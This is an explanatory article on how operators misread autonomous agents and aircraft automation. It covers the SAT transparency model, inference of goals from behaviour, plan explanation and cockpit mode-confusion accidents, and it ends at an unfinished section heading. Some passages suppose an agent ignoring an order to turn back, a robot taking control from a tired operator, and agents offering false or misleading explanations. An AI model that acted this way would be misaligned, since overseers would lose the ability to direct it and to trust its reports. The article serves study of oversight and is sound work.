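# Transparency in human-autonomy teaming: why operators misread AI agents, and whether agents that explain themselves help

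## What an operator needs to know about an autonomous teammate

In human-autonomy teaming, people and autonomous agents depend on each other to reach a common goal. Researchers study it in military drone control, self-driving cars, aviation and nuclear control rooms. In all of these, a person has to know enough about what the machine is doing to decide whether to let it continue.

An operator might be managing several uncrewed vehicles during the defence of a base when one of them, a small aircraft assigned to search the road ahead of a convoy, leaves its route and turns east without being told to. It may have lost its radio link and be flying to a rendezvous point, as its standing instructions require. It may also be low on fuel, avoiding a threat its sensors detected, or following a false satellite-navigation signal from an adversary. All of these look the same on the map. The operator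 has to work out what the aircraft is doing, why, what it will do next and whether to step in, while still managing the other vehicles.

Airline pilots asked much the same questions once computers had taken over much of the flying. Earl Wiener (1989), reporting to NASA on crews of advanced-technology aircraft, found that pilots were enthusiastic about the aircraft but disagreed about how automation affected their workload, errors and ability to manage the flight. Woods and Sarter (1998), in *Learning from Automation Surprises and "Going Sour" Accidents*, extended Wiener's list of the questions pilots ask when describing incidents. The list includes "What is it doing now?", "Why did it do this?" and "How did I get into this mode?", along with questions about what the machine will do next and how to stop it. It also includes the complaint "Unless you stare at it, changes can creep in", which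 is a greater problem for someone who has to watch several vehicles and can stare at only one.

An operator is the person who supervises, directs or works alongside the agent and can intervene. An agent is a machine system that chooses and carries out actions towards a goal. The US Defense Science Board's *Summer Study on Autonomy* (2016) uses that choice to distinguish autonomy from older automation. An automated system follows prescriptive rules without deviation, while an autonomous one composes and selects among courses of action using its knowledge of the world, itself and the situation. An autopilot that holds an altitude is therefore automation, and an aircraft that replans its own search is an agent, though it still acts within bounds that somebody set. But the literature uses the two words interchangeably, as van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir (2022) observe in *Agent Transparency, Situation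 Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance*, so a study of "automation" may well concern an agent.

The operator needs situation awareness in the moment, which the human-factors researcher Mica Endsley divided in 1995 into perceiving what is happening, understanding it and projecting what comes next. Here that would mean noticing the turn, recognising the lost-link procedure and expecting the aircraft at the rendezvous point in ten minutes. Much of this depends on the operator's mental model, a working picture of how the agent behaves and why. An operator who has learned the lost-link procedure may need only a glance at the map, while one who hasn't may send a patrol after an aircraft that is working properly. Woods and Sarter found that the potential for surprise is greatest when users have gaps in their mental models and the machine acts without fresh instructions and gives weak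 feedback about what it is doing and will do next. The turning aircraft could easily meet all three conditions.

Good awareness should lead to appropriate reliance, which means accepting the agent's output when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. *Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency* (Chen, Procci and colleagues, 2014), a US Army Research Laboratory report, sets out the possible outcomes. Accepting a correct diversion is proper use, overriding a correct one is disuse, and accepting a wrong one is misuse. Overriding a wrong diversion counts as a success only if the operator's own correction is sound. If the operator rightly doubts the agent but adjusts its plan wrongly, the report labels the outcome "error". The aim is therefore appropriate reliance rather than more trust, and Chen and colleagues expect a good interface to lower trust in an agent that the operator can see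 is unreliable.

### Judging, supervising and watching

Operators work with agents in different ways, and the experiments differ accordingly. In six of the 17 experiments that van de Merwe and colleagues reviewed, people judged an agent's proposals. For example, an agent might suggest plans for which uncrewed vehicles to send to defend a base, and the participant would choose the best one. In another study, participants played air traffic controllers and accepted or rejected the agent's advice on keeping aircraft apart. In these experiments, the agent waits for the participant's decision, and the experimenter can usually mark that decision right or wrong.

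In five studies, participants supervised agents that were already acting. Licensed nuclear operators watched an agent run a plant and stepped in when it was interrupted, and drone operators manually steered their aircraft away from hazards. A supervisor has to notice that a decision is needed before making one, and the agent keeps acting in the meantime. In the last six studies, participants only monitored the machine, either riding in a self-driving vehicle or watching a robotic squad member on video, and were not asked to intervene. A better display can improve what these participants understand, but they can't use that understanding to improve the agent's performance.

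The operator at the base may fill all of these roles within an hour by approving a search plan, calling back an aircraft that strays, and loosely monitoring a vehicle that another unit controls. A result found in one role does not always hold in another. An operator comparing two plans has time to read a few lines of reasoning that would be useless to one supervising five moving vehicles.

In *Designing Intent Communication for Agent-Human Collaboration*, Li, Chiossi and colleagues (2025) sort the human roles differently, into bystanders, partners who divide a task with the agent, and people who share control of one task with it in real time. A bystander, such as a pedestrian in front of an autonomous car, badly needs to know what the machine intends but has no authority over it, so is not an operator in the sense used here.

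### Barriers to trust

The Defense Science Board named six barriers to trust in teams of people and autonomous machines. A machine may sense and reason in ways unlike a human's. It may lack awareness of its own condition or surroundings. Its interface may slow communication down, and if it learns, it will outgrow the tests it passed before deployment. The other barriers come closest to the operator's daily difficulties: low observability, predictability, directability and auditability, and low mutual understanding of common goals. (The Board takes observability, predictability and directability from coactive design, a framework for building machines that people and other machines will depend on.)

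The straying aircraft shows that these are separate problems, since each quality can fail even when the others do not.

Observability is how well the operator can see the agent's current state and actions. If the aircraft's transmitter fails but its receiver still works, the map freezes, but an operator who knows the lost-link rule can still tell where the aircraft is going and order it back. Predictability is how well the operator can anticipate the agent's next actions. It can fail even when the display works perfectly, if the operator learns of each turn only as it happens. An agent that learns is harder to predict because its behavior drifts away from the mental model its operator built earlier. The Board suggests giving operators a history of the agent's training, similar to a soldier's service record, or having people and machines rehearse missions together.

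Directability is how easily the operator can redirect, constrain or stop the agent and have the change take effect. An operator may see the turn and know where it leads, but find that the order to resume the search will take effect only at the next waypoint, after the convoy has passed. Auditability matters after the mission, and for this the Board asks for an unalterable and comprehensible record of the reasoning behind the machine's decisions. Without one, even if the mission goes well, nobody may be able to tell whether the aircraft turned back because it was low on fuel or because of a faulty gauge that will fail again.

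Shared goals are a separate requirement. The operator and the agent must pursue the same ends with the same priorities, and each must be able to tell that they do. Suppose the agent ranks keeping its fuel reserve above watching the road without interruption, and the operator ranks them the opposite way. The operator will keep overriding the same diversion all afternoon, even though the display is accurate, the agent's next move is obvious, the aircraft obeys every command and the log is complete.

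The Board's example comes from commercial aircraft accidents in the 1990s. The crew might be trying to stay on the glide slope, the descent path to the runway, while the flight management computer was executing a go-around, which means abandoning the landing and climbing away. The Board believes that better training can help with such conflicts, but that future systems may also need more awareness of the operator's goals.

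### Agent transparency and the SAT model

Chen and colleagues define agent transparency as the degree to which an interface lets the operator understand the agent's intent, reasoning, future plans and performance. This makes transparency a property of the interface rather than a measure of what the operator has understood. Li and colleagues state that transparency alone does not guarantee situation awareness, which also depends on timing, attention and the demands of the task.

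Research on agent transparency concerns what Van de Merwe and colleagues call "seeing into" a machine, but engineers sometimes use "transparency" for nearly the opposite, "seeing through" it. A person who steers a single robot by remote control wants to see through the technology. With little delay and an immersive display, they stop noticing it and the distant scene feels present. The operator of several self-directing vehicles needs to see into them, so the interface has to make each agent more noticeable and show what it is doing, why, and what it will do next.

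Chen and colleagues sorted the information an operator might need into three levels, following Endsley's account of situation awareness. They called this the Situation awareness-based Agent Transparency (SAT) model.

Level 1 covers the agent's current state, goals, intentions and proposed actions. For the aircraft over the road, this means its part in the search, its fuel, speed and altitude, and its route on the map. Chen and colleagues describe a prototype control station that draws a possible path as a dashed line, then makes it solid once the operator confirms the plan.

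Level 2 adds the reasoning behind those actions and the constraints the agent took into account. Chen and colleagues describe a fuel display in which coloured blocks show how much each stage of a plan will burn and a red line marks the point for refuelling. If the next leg of the search would cross the red line, the operator can see why the aircraft turned. Another design uses larger icons for vehicles that can reach the target sooner, and opacity to show how well each vehicle's equipment fits the task. The operator can then see why the agent passed over the nearest vehicle.

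Level 3 adds projected outcomes, with their likelihood and uncertainty. The display would show when the aircraft is expected back over the road and how likely it is to finish before the convoy arrives. A wide margin around the projected path would show uncertainty about how the flight will go. A colour code could indicate that the agent used an old weather report in its planning.

Chen and colleagues also sketch a display for a vehicle that has lost its communications link. A red X and a time show where and when the link dropped. A second X cancels the old destination, a new dashed line shows where the vehicle's instructions now send it, and a circle shows where it will go once the link returns. They assign all of this to level 2, although most of it concerns routes and destinations, which their own definition places at level 1. The boundaries between levels are not firm, and other researchers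 draw them differently. Li and colleagues also use three levels, but place goals at level 2 and planned actions at level 3. A finding that "level 3 information helps" therefore means little without checking what participants were shown.

The levels need not build on each other either. In Endsley's account, awareness builds up from perception to projection, but Chen and colleagues allow that an operator short of time might decide well from the proposed action and its projected outcome, without the reasoning. Leaving out information can help because every extra item takes time to read, and they expect more information to increase workload, at least where the agent does not save the operator some calculation in return. All 17 experiments that van de Merwe and colleagues collected compared less information with progressively more, so they cannot easily show whether the projected outcome would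 have been just as useful without the reasoning.

SAT covers what an agent shows the operator, but not whether the operator can control it. The aircraft could display its goal, reasons and forecast and still ignore the order to turn back. Chen and colleagues cite earlier work that counts directability, the operator's ability to redirect the agent, as part of transparency, but their own definition leaves it out. The narrower definition is more useful because it lets researchers measure the benefit of understanding an agent separately from the benefit of being able to redirect it.

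The original model also barely covers the agent's information about the operator, which Lyons (2013) had already included in *Being Transparent about Transparency*. One half of his model, robot-to-human transparency, resembles SAT and covers the robot's purpose, its current task and progress, the principles it uses to analyse data, and its understanding of the environment. Lyons gives the example of a search-and-rescue robot that hovers in one spot for a long time. The hovering makes sense if the operator knows that the robot is checking victims for signs of life, but suggests a fault if it is supposed to be returning to base.

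The other half, robot-of-human transparency, concerns what the robot has registered about the people it works with. This includes which tasks belong to the robot, which belong to the human, and how much autonomy the robot currently has. It also includes the human's condition. A robot that detects an overloaded operator might recommend taking on more of the work itself, and one that detects fatigue might raise an alert or, where safety is at stake, take control. At the base, such an agent could start rerouting vehicles that it had previously left to the operator. This might help, but an operator who missed the change would see another unexplained turn on the map.

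*Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness* (2018) later revised the SAT model so that the agent also receives the human's goals and reasoning. It describes an agent that reports which constraints shaped its plan and an operator who, knowing something the agent does not, tells it to disregard one of them. In the vehicle case, the aircraft's display might show that it turned to avoid a threat. An operator with a new intelligence report that the threat has gone could then tell the agent to drop that constraint and resume searching the road. Without the stated reason, the operator would not have known which assumption to correct.

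## Why actions alone do not reveal goals and plans

An operator who sees an aircraft turn east and wants to know where it is going has to work backwards from the turn to a goal that would explain it. Computer scientists call this inverse planning, the reverse of working out which actions will reach a goal. *Open Challenges and Opportunities in Human-Agent Systems* (Mirsky, Sreedharan and colleagues, 2026) describes it as looking for the goals and constraints that could explain the observed actions.

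The calculation follows Bayes' rule:

P(goal | actions) ∝ P(actions | goal) × P(goal)

P(goal) is how likely a goal seemed before the agent moved. P(actions | goal) is how likely an agent with that goal is to act this way. The observer multiplies the two for every candidate goal, then scales the results so they add up to one (the sign ∝ means "is proportional to").

To calculate P(actions | goal), the observer needs a theory of how agents choose. A common one is noisy rationality, under which an agent picks an action or a path with probability proportional to the exponential of its value. Each one-unit drop in value makes a path about 2.7 times less likely. A drone that only has to keep its path short may still take a detour, but the observer should expect long detours less often than short ones.

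### A drone with two possible destinations

Suppose an operator knows that a drone will visit site A or site B and thinks the two equally likely. The drone's first leg suits both sites equally well, so the operator's belief stays at 50/50 no matter how closely they watch. The drone then takes a path that is the shortest route to B but two units longer than the shortest route to A.

The probability of a path also depends on a normalising constant, which sums over all the paths the drone could have taken to that site. If the constant is the same for both sites, the path is about 0.14 (exp(-2)) times as likely under A as under B. The probability of A is then 0.14/1.14, or about 0.12.

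But the drone may see something that the operator can't. Say the operator allows a 30% chance that an obstacle missing from the map blocks the direct route to A, which would make the drone's path the most efficient one to A as well. The likelihood of the path under A, relative to B, rises to 0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 0.14, or about 0.39. The probability of A then more than doubles, to about 0.28, even though the operator hasn't seen the drone do anything new.

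The probability of A also depends on how good a planner the operator thinks the drone is. With no hidden obstacle, it falls to about 0.02 if the operator assumes a careful planner, for which each unit of cost counts double. It is about 0.27 if the operator assumes a sloppy planner, for which each unit counts half.

An observer who assumes noisy rationality also treats mistakes as random, but many are systematic. If a drone's compass always pulls east, the drone will keep making eastward detours, and the observer will count each one as new evidence and grow steadily more certain that its goal lies in the east. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, note that repeated suboptimal actions distort inferences based on noisy rationality.

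The formula describes what an ideal observer could conclude, and experiments are needed to find out how closely real people follow it. But even an ideal observer cannot always infer an agent's goals and plans from its actions alone.

### Different goals behind the same behaviour

Inverse reinforcement learning is the general study of this problem. The observer sees an agent's policy, the rule that gives its action in every state, and tries to infer its reward function, which scores how good each state or outcome is for the agent. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell, who introduced the problem in 2000, recognised that infinitely many reward functions may fit one policy.

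Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, restate Ng and Russell's condition for a reward function to fit an agent's behavior. In every state, the agent's choice must be worth at least as much as any alternative, assuming the agent returns to its usual policy afterwards. These comparisons rule out some reward functions, but usually a whole region of them still fits. A reward of zero everywhere always fits, because every action is then optimal.

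Some of this ambiguity is harmless. Doubling every reward, or adding five to each, would not change what the agent does in any situation.

Other ambiguities do matter. Amin and Singh give the example of an agent in a maze that takes the shortest path to square x from wherever it starts. Only x may be rewarding, or square y may also be rewarding, but less so, and the agent passes through y whenever that doesn't lengthen its trip. An observer cannot tell which is true from the agent's behavior in this maze, but would need to know to predict what the agent will do when someone blocks the way to x.

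Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, worked out exactly how much ambiguity about an agent's reward function remains under the standard theories of choice. The result is fairly encouraging for a noisily rational agent. If the observer knows the agent's full policy and has the right model of the environment, all the reward functions that fit will rank every possible policy in the same order. The agent's errors help because it makes serious ones less often than minor ones, which shows how much each matters, whereas a perfectly optimal agent shows only its top choice.

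The guarantee no longer holds when the environment changes. For example, two drones might each have to choose between a detour worth 7 and a windy gap, where they have an even chance of getting through or having to turn back. The first drone gets a reward of 10 for getting through and nothing for turning back, while the second gets 5 either way. Both expect 5 from the gap, so both take the detour, and an observer could never tell them apart by watching them in that wind. On a calm day, when any drone that tries the gap will get through, the first drone flies through it and the second still takes the detour.

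Skalse and Abate also show that even a very small error in the observer's model of how actions lead to outcomes can produce a large error in the inferred reward. An operator with a slightly outdated map could therefore badly misread the drone's goal, though this is a worst-case result and doesn't mean that such an operator will usually do so.

### A different goal or a bad plan

These results assume that the observer knows how the agent turns its goals into actions. Armstrong and Mindermann drop that assumption. They describe behaviour as produced by a reward function and a planner together, where the planner is the procedure, including any biases, that turns rewards into actions. The observer sees only the resulting policy and has to infer both the reward function and the planner from it.

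An agent's policy does not uniquely determine its reward function. For any policy and any reward function, there is some planner that produces that policy when given that reward, because a planner can ignore the reward and output the same policy regardless.

Three drones with different goals and planners could all fly the most efficient route to B every time. The first is rational. Its reward function, R, is highest at B, and it chooses whatever earns the most reward. The second is anti-rational. Its reward function is -R, which is lowest at B, but it chooses whatever earns the least reward, so it also flies to B. The third has a reward of zero everywhere, and its planner produces the same route whatever the reward. Because all three behave identically in every situation, watching them for longer will not show which is which.

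The anti-rational drone may seem a contrived explanation, but an observer can't rule it out by preferring simpler ones. Armstrong and Mindermann measured simplicity as the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward. The programs for the rational and anti-rational drones are almost equally long, because turning one into the other takes only two minus signs, one on the planner and one on the reward. The indifferent drone needs little more than a program for the policy itself. Any other explanation must also generate that policy, so its program can't be much shorter.

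For people, choosing the simplest account may even lead to the wrong one. Describing someone's goals and biases separately means specifying, for example, how much an irrelevant number affects what they will pay for chocolate and why it has less effect for wine. Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that a believable account of a person is therefore longer than the empty accounts, though their argument is informal.

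Armstrong and Mindermann's paper is about machines that try to infer what people want. Their theorem holds for any policy, so it also applies to people who try to interpret machines. It is less of a problem in that case, because an operator knows that engineers wrote the drone's route planner to keep costs down and that no drone on sale is anti-rational. Armstrong and Mindermann accept that outside assumptions like these, which they call normative assumptions, can determine an agent's goals, but they maintain that an observer cannot get those assumptions from behaviour alone.

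The operator still faces a milder and much more common version of the problem. If a drone's path is two units longer than necessary to reach A, the drone may have a good planner and be heading to B, or a faulty planner and be heading to A. The operator should leave the drone alone if it has a good planner and orders to visit B, but someone may need to take over if the planner is faulty.

### Testing the agent

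Amin and Singh address this ambiguity by experimenting. If the observer can change the agent's surroundings and watch again, each new environment may rule out more reward functions. In their maze, moving the walls shows that y is also rewarding. Moving them again shows roughly how rewarding it is, since the agent settles for y when x is at least 11 steps away and y is no more than four steps away.

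An observer with complete control over the environment needs few experiments. The observer finds the best state by making the agent choose between pairs of states, which halves the list of candidates each time, and finds the worst state in the same way. To place the other states between these two, the observer offers the agent a choice between staying put and gambling on the best or worst state, then adjusts the odds until the agent's choice changes. The observer can test many states in one experiment, so the number of experiments grows only with the logarithm of the number of states and of the precision required. About 20 experiments would be enough for 100 states and a precision of one part in a hundred.

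Amin and Singh concede that nobody has this much control. In one simulation, the experimenter could only build walls in a ten-by-ten grid, where one square was worth 10, five were worth 1 and the rest were worth nothing. On average, the best single-maze method misjudged the value of at least one square by more than 5. The researchers did better with a series of mazes, choosing each one for how far it would narrow the remaining possibilities.

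Before deployment, an operator's organisation could learn a good deal about a drone's priorities by testing it under different conditions. A test team can send a simulated drone towards the same two sites a hundred times, with an obstacle on one run and a fuel shortage on the next, and learn whether it puts keeping its fuel reserve ahead of watching the road. The joint rehearsals that the Defense Science Board suggested could serve the same purpose. During a mission, the operator sees only the one path the drone takes. They might order it to hold and see where it heads when released, but that uses fuel and could leave a convoy uncovered.

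Tests also show what the drone prefers in general, but the operator usually wants to know which site it is flying to now and what its sensors have just picked up. Because Amin and Singh assume an optimal agent, Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem still applies to their tests. An anti-rational drone, which always picks the worst action by its own reward function, would appear optimal in every test, and the observer would infer the opposite of its real reward function.

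### What the operator does not share with the agent

In ordinary operations, an operator is more likely to misread an agent because the two have different information than because the agent plans in an unusual way. The example assumed a 30% chance of a hidden obstacle, but a real operator has little basis for choosing a figure. An operator who forgets that there could be a hidden obstacle will misread the drone, with some confidence, whenever it avoids something that isn't on the map.

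Agents also replan. Suppose the drone sets off towards A on a leg that would waste three cost units if its goal were B. It then receives new orders and turns towards B, on a leg that would waste two cost units if its goal were still A. An operator who assumes one goal throughout will judge the path as a whole and put the probability of A at about 0.73, even though the drone is now heading for B. The operator could allow for changes of goal, but would then have to treat every small deviation as a possible sign of one.

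Operators also supply reasons for an agent's actions themselves. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that people often agree about what others want and when they are being irrational. Under the theorem, they could not do this from observation alone, so they must share assumptions about what sensible behaviour looks like. This works imperfectly even among people, and the paper cites research in which Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways.

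An operator who applies those assumptions to a machine may badly misread it. A human pilot who circles a village twice has probably seen something, but a drone may circle because its software requires two passes before it can mark an area as searched. Sreedharan, Kulkarni and Kambhampati (2024), in *Explainable Human-AI Interaction*, warn that people tend to anthropomorphise anything that behaves even remotely like a person.

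Sreedharan and colleagues also observe that people ask for explanations when behaviour departs from what they expect, whether or not it is wrong. A toddler who plays the best possible chess move is puzzling even though the move is correct. An agent that has been misled but behaves as expected is more dangerous for an operator, because nobody asks for an explanation. For example, a drone following a false navigation signal may happen to fly the route the operator expected.

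### Explanation as model reconciliation

If an operator misunderstands an agent because they have different pictures of the task, a useful explanation should correct that difference. Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues (2017) made this idea precise in *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation*. They objected that earlier systems explained plans entirely in terms of the system's own model, a practice they called a soliloquy. Such an explanation may be enough for an engineer who knows the system well, but not for someone who understands the task differently.

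In their account, a model consists of a starting state, a goal, and a list of actions with their requirements, effects and costs. The agent and the human each have their own model of the agent's task. A plan needs explaining when it is the lowest-cost plan in the agent's model but not in the human's. An explanation is a set of corrections to the human's model, all consistent with the agent's, that brings the plan closer to being the lowest-cost plan in the human's model. The explanation is complete if the plan becomes the lowest-cost one.

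One example is a mobile robot called Fetch, which has to tuck in its arm and lower its torso before it drives, or it may topple over. To deliver a block, Fetch picks it up, tucks in its arm, drives across and puts the block down. A person who doesn't know about the balance problem sees the tucking as a wasted step. The fact that driving requires a tucked arm is enough to explain it.

The person still doesn't know that driving also requires a lowered torso, or that tucking the arm lowers the torso automatically. The explanation leaves out both facts because the plan makes sense without them. But if the person later learns only that the torso must be down, and not that tucking the arm lowers it, the plan will seem to be missing a step. Chakraborti and colleagues call an explanation monotonic if no later correction can undo it in this way. Monotonic explanations are safer over a long working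 relationship, but may have to include more facts.

The drone's operator may likewise have the wrong starting state because their map lacks the obstacle, or the wrong goal because they missed the new orders. They may also be wrong about what the drone can do, perhaps because they don't know that it can't climb steeply with a full load. The drone could transmit every difference between its map and the operator's, but after an earthquake that might mean listing hundreds of blocked streets. The shortest complete explanation of the detour mentions only the obstacle on the way to A.

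People seem to explain plans in much the same way when they have to be brief. Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues (2018), in a follow-up study also titled *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation*, asked students to play a search-and-rescue robot and justify its routes to a teammate with an outdated map. Each student explained 12 plans by marking changes on that map. The 12 students who could say as much as they liked mostly marked every difference. Most of the 10 students asked to use as little information as possible gave something like the shortest complete explanation.

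Both groups were more convinced that map corrections were necessary than that they were sufficient, and many students added notes in their own words. This part of the small study tested how people give explanations, not whether the explanations helped anyone. Brevity alone also does not identify the best explanation, because several may be equally short. *The Emerging Landscape of Explainable AI Planning and Decision Making* (2020) reports that users value some explanations more than others even when they are equivalent in theory.

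An agent can also avoid the need for an explanation by choosing a plan the operator expects, which researchers call an explicable plan. Such a plan may be less efficient, and sometimes it is impossible. The drone, for example, cannot follow the route the operator expects from an old map if an obstacle now blocks it.

The largest assumption in the 2017 paper is that the agent already knows the human's model. This is fairly realistic for maps, because a control station has a record of what it has displayed, though not of what the operator noticed or remembers.

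*Model Reconciliation through Explainability and Collaborative Recovery in Assistive Robotics* (2026) calls the assumption unrealistic for robots that help people with everyday tasks, because users can't be expected to spell out everything they believe. Its method uses a language model to guess from the user's question where the user's model differs from the robot's. *Explainable Planning for Hybrid Systems* (2026) describes another approach, which is to find one explanation that works for several models the user might have. This is safer when the agent is unsure what the operator knows, but the explanation may repeat things the operator already knows.

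*Structured State Reconciliation for Human-AI Task Handover* (2026) combines human reports with machine data into a single estimate of the task's state when one party hands the task to another, and it tracks where each item came from. An operator who takes over the drone would learn where it is and what it has searched, without the system first having to work out what the operator believed.

### What a message can add

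A message can give the operator information that the drone's movements do not. During the first leg, when the path suits A and B equally well, the operator can learn from a message which one is the goal. The operator can also learn about an obstacle that only the drone has detected, or what the drone will do if its fuel runs low, without waiting for that to happen.

To understand the flight, however, the operator needs to know about both the obstacle and the destination. Suppose the drone reports the obstacle on the direct route to A, as it would wherever it was going. The observed path is now an equally good route to both sites, so the probability of A rises from 0.12 to 0.5. The operator no longer has reason to think that a drone going to A would have avoided this path, but still doesn't know whether it is going to A. If the drone instead reports only that it is going to A, the operator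 knows the destination but may suspect a fault.

All this assumes the message is true. If the drone names the correct site 95% of the time, its saying that it is heading for A raises the probability of A from 0.12 to about 0.72. At 80%, the probability rises only to about 0.35, and the operator should still think B more likely. At 50%, it stays at 0.12. An operator who always believes the drone would be certain of A in all three cases.

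The operator also has to understand the message, and a correct fact in plain words may not be enough. Chakraborti and colleagues assume that the human can plan as well as the machine, so the best plan is obvious once the human's model is correct. But an operator watching five vehicles may read "obstacle at grid 14" and have no time to work out that every other route is slower. It would help if the drone added that the next-best route takes six minutes longer.

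Operators may not notice when an explanation is false. Sreedharan and colleagues warn that people can be satisfied with misleading explanations that match what they want to hear, and Mirsky and colleagues make a similar point about fluent rationales from language models. Whether deployed agents give their real reasons is an empirical question, and Sreedharan and colleagues offer one way to check. A decision should change when the stated reason for it no longer holds. If a bank refuses a loan for lack of collateral and the applicant then produces some, the bank should reconsider. If the drone gives an obstacle as the reason for its detour, then takes the same detour on the next trip after the obstacle has gone, the operator has good reason to doubt the explanation.

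## Accidents and field studies in which operators misread automation

Airline pilots have faced the drone operator's problem since the 1980s, when airlines began flying jets with flight management systems. Pilots enter a route, and the system can then steer the aircraft along it for most of the flight. The system has many modes, each with its own rules for controlling the aircraft. One mode follows a planned descent path, while another holds whatever rate of descent the pilot dials in. Small text labels on the pilots' displays show which modes are active. The system is automation rather than an agent, but it can change modes without a command from the pilot.

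### What surprised airline pilots

For *Cognitive Engineering in Aerospace Application* (1993), Nadine Sarter and David Woods sent a questionnaire to 887 Boeing 737-300 pilots at one airline and received 135 replies. Of the pilots who replied, 45% agreed that the plane's automation still had modes and features they didn't understand. Among those new to computerised cockpits, 54% agreed, compared with 11% of the 19 who had flown one before.

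Pilots also described specific incidents in the questionnaire. They reported 54 problems with entering data, many caused by differences between the three software versions then in use. Another 38 reports concerned how the system calculated and flew a descent, and 28 concerned mode changes that the pilots had not commanded. For example, if a pilot asked for too steep a climb, the system switched to a mode that protected the airspeed, and the rate of climb could change sharply.

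In one incident, air traffic control told a crew to level off at 29,000 feet instead of the planned 31,000. The crew did so but left the old cruising altitude in the computer. At the point where the descent should have begun, the aircraft stayed level and slowed from 280 knots to 190. Once the crew started the descent themselves, the computer descended at 6,000 feet a minute to get back to its planned path. This triggered an air traffic control alert, and the aircraft accelerated to its maximum permitted speed.

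These counts can't show how often surprises happen on ordinary flights, because only 15% of the pilots replied and the questionnaire asked them to recall as many surprises as they could.

Sarter and Woods also observed ten crews during 15 simulator sessions as they learned to fly the aircraft. The crews soon mastered routine tasks, but by the end of training many still had trouble with unfamiliar situations. A pilot might correctly describe how the autothrottle, which sets engine power, behaved during a normal take-off, but be unable to apply that knowledge when asked about an aborted one.

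For their third study, the researchers built these difficulties into a one-hour simulated flight from Los Angeles to San Francisco. Of the twenty pilots who took part, fourteen had flown the aircraft in airline service and six were finishing their training. Fewer than six of the twenty had trouble with routine tasks such as changing the route, but most did badly when something unusual happened.

Before take-off, the pilots had to say how they would abandon it at 40 knots. At that speed, they needed to disconnect the autothrottle, or it would push the throttles forward again after they had pulled them back. Sixteen of the 20 left out this step. One of the four who included it did so only because he thought it was standard procedure. The pilots only described the manoeuvre, so some might have held the throttles back in practice, as two of them suggested. Sarter and Woods doubted that a pilot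 who didn't expect the throttles to move would think to do this.

Later in the flight, the researchers cut the radio signal that guides the aircraft down to the runway. The guidance symbols disappeared, but some pilots took several minutes to notice, even though they were looking directly at the display. Missing symbols are harder to notice than a new warning.

Seven pilots did not know how to leave the automatic approach mode once it had locked on to the runway signals. A pilot may have to do this quickly if air traffic control orders a turn to avoid another aircraft. In the earlier survey, one crew in this position tried two other modes, neither of which engaged, and finally turned off all the automation.

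Some pilots also entered a new target, such as an altitude, but forgot to activate a mode to reach it. Five of the six trainees did this at least once, compared with two of the 14 experienced pilots. Sarter and Woods suggest that pilots were communicating with the system as they would with a colleague, who would understand a new altitude as an instruction to fly to it.

Experience helped with some tasks, but even experienced pilots were unaware of gaps in their mental models. "I never knew that I did not know this," one participant said afterwards. A pilot can fly for years using a few familiar modes without meeting a situation that exposes these gaps.

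### How mode confusion happens

Mode confusion begins when the system changes mode without the pilot realising it. The system may change mode because it has reached a target altitude or a safety limit, or because the pilot pressed a button that had an unintended effect. A small label changes on the display, but a pilot who isn't expecting a new mode has little reason to check it, and keeps predicting the aircraft's behaviour from the old mode.

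Those predictions may be correct for a while, because two modes can produce the same behaviour at first, just as the drone's first leg suited both sites equally well. Woods and Sarter found that crews generally discovered their mistake from the aircraft's behaviour rather than from the display, for example when the aircraft flew through the altitude where they expected it to level off. If the aircraft is close to the ground, the crew may not have time to recover.

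Sarter and Woods use the 1990 crash of an Airbus A320 at Bangalore to illustrate this. The aircraft had a mode called "open descent", which set the engines to idle, maintained speed by adjusting pitch, and ignored any altitude limits in the flight plan. Pilots could select this mode directly, but it also came on if they chose a lower altitude when the aircraft was within 200 feet of its previous target.

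The pilot apparently didn't realise that the aircraft was this close. He would therefore have expected the lower altitude to change only the target, and had no reason to look for a new mode. The aircraft descended too steeply with its engines at idle. The crew discovered the problem about ten seconds before impact, too late for engine power to prevent the crash.

Displays can also make different commands look alike. In one airliner, pilots entered either a vertical speed or a descent angle in the same window, depending on the display mode. A descent of 2,500 feet per minute looked almost the same as one of 2.5 degrees, so pilots had to check a separate label to tell which command the system would follow.

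### China Airlines 140 at Nagoya

On 26 April 1994, the first officer of China Airlines Flight 140 was flying an Airbus A300 by hand towards Nagoya, Japan. At about 1,000 feet, he accidentally triggered a lever on the throttles that engaged go-around mode. According to the US Federal Aviation Administration's *Airbus 300B4-622R*, thrust increased and the aircraft rose above the glide path.

The captain noticed the mistake and told the first officer to disengage the mode, but it remained active. The crew then engaged the autopilot and continued trying to land. The first officer, on the captain's instructions, kept pushing the control column forward to bring the nose down. The autopilot, still in go-around mode, countered this by moving the horizontal stabiliser, the large adjustable surface at the tail, towards its nose-up limit.

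The crew could see the go-around label and the aircraft's position above the glide path, and the first officer could feel the column resisting him. They seem to have inferred that he could override the autopilot by pushing harder. They had no direct warning that the stabiliser was moving further out of position, or that pushing was making the problem worse.

When the crew disconnected the autopilot, the stabiliser stayed where it was. Automatic stall protection then increased engine power, which pushed the nose up further. The captain took over but couldn't regain control, and the aircraft stalled and crashed, killing 264 of the 271 people on board.

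Unlike the pilot at Bangalore, this crew knew which mode was active, but they didn't understand how the autopilot would respond to the control column in that mode, and they couldn't exit it. Observability, predictability and directability all failed. The crew and the autopilot also had opposite goals, the same conflict between landing and going around that the Defense Science Board describes.

FlightGlobal's *Japan blames Airbus and China Airlines for 1994 Nagoya airport* reports that the investigators also blamed the design of the flight-control computer, the pilots' errors and the airline's poor training. *A306, vicinity Nagoya Japan, 1994*, a summary of the investigation, adds that the captain made the situation worse by taking over too late.

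Airbus had offered a modification that would have let a pilot disconnect the autopilot in go-around mode by pushing firmly on the column, but China Airlines had not yet installed it on this aircraft. A display of the stabiliser's movement might have helped the crew understand the problem, but the modification would have worked even if they had not understood it.

### Asiana 214 at San Francisco

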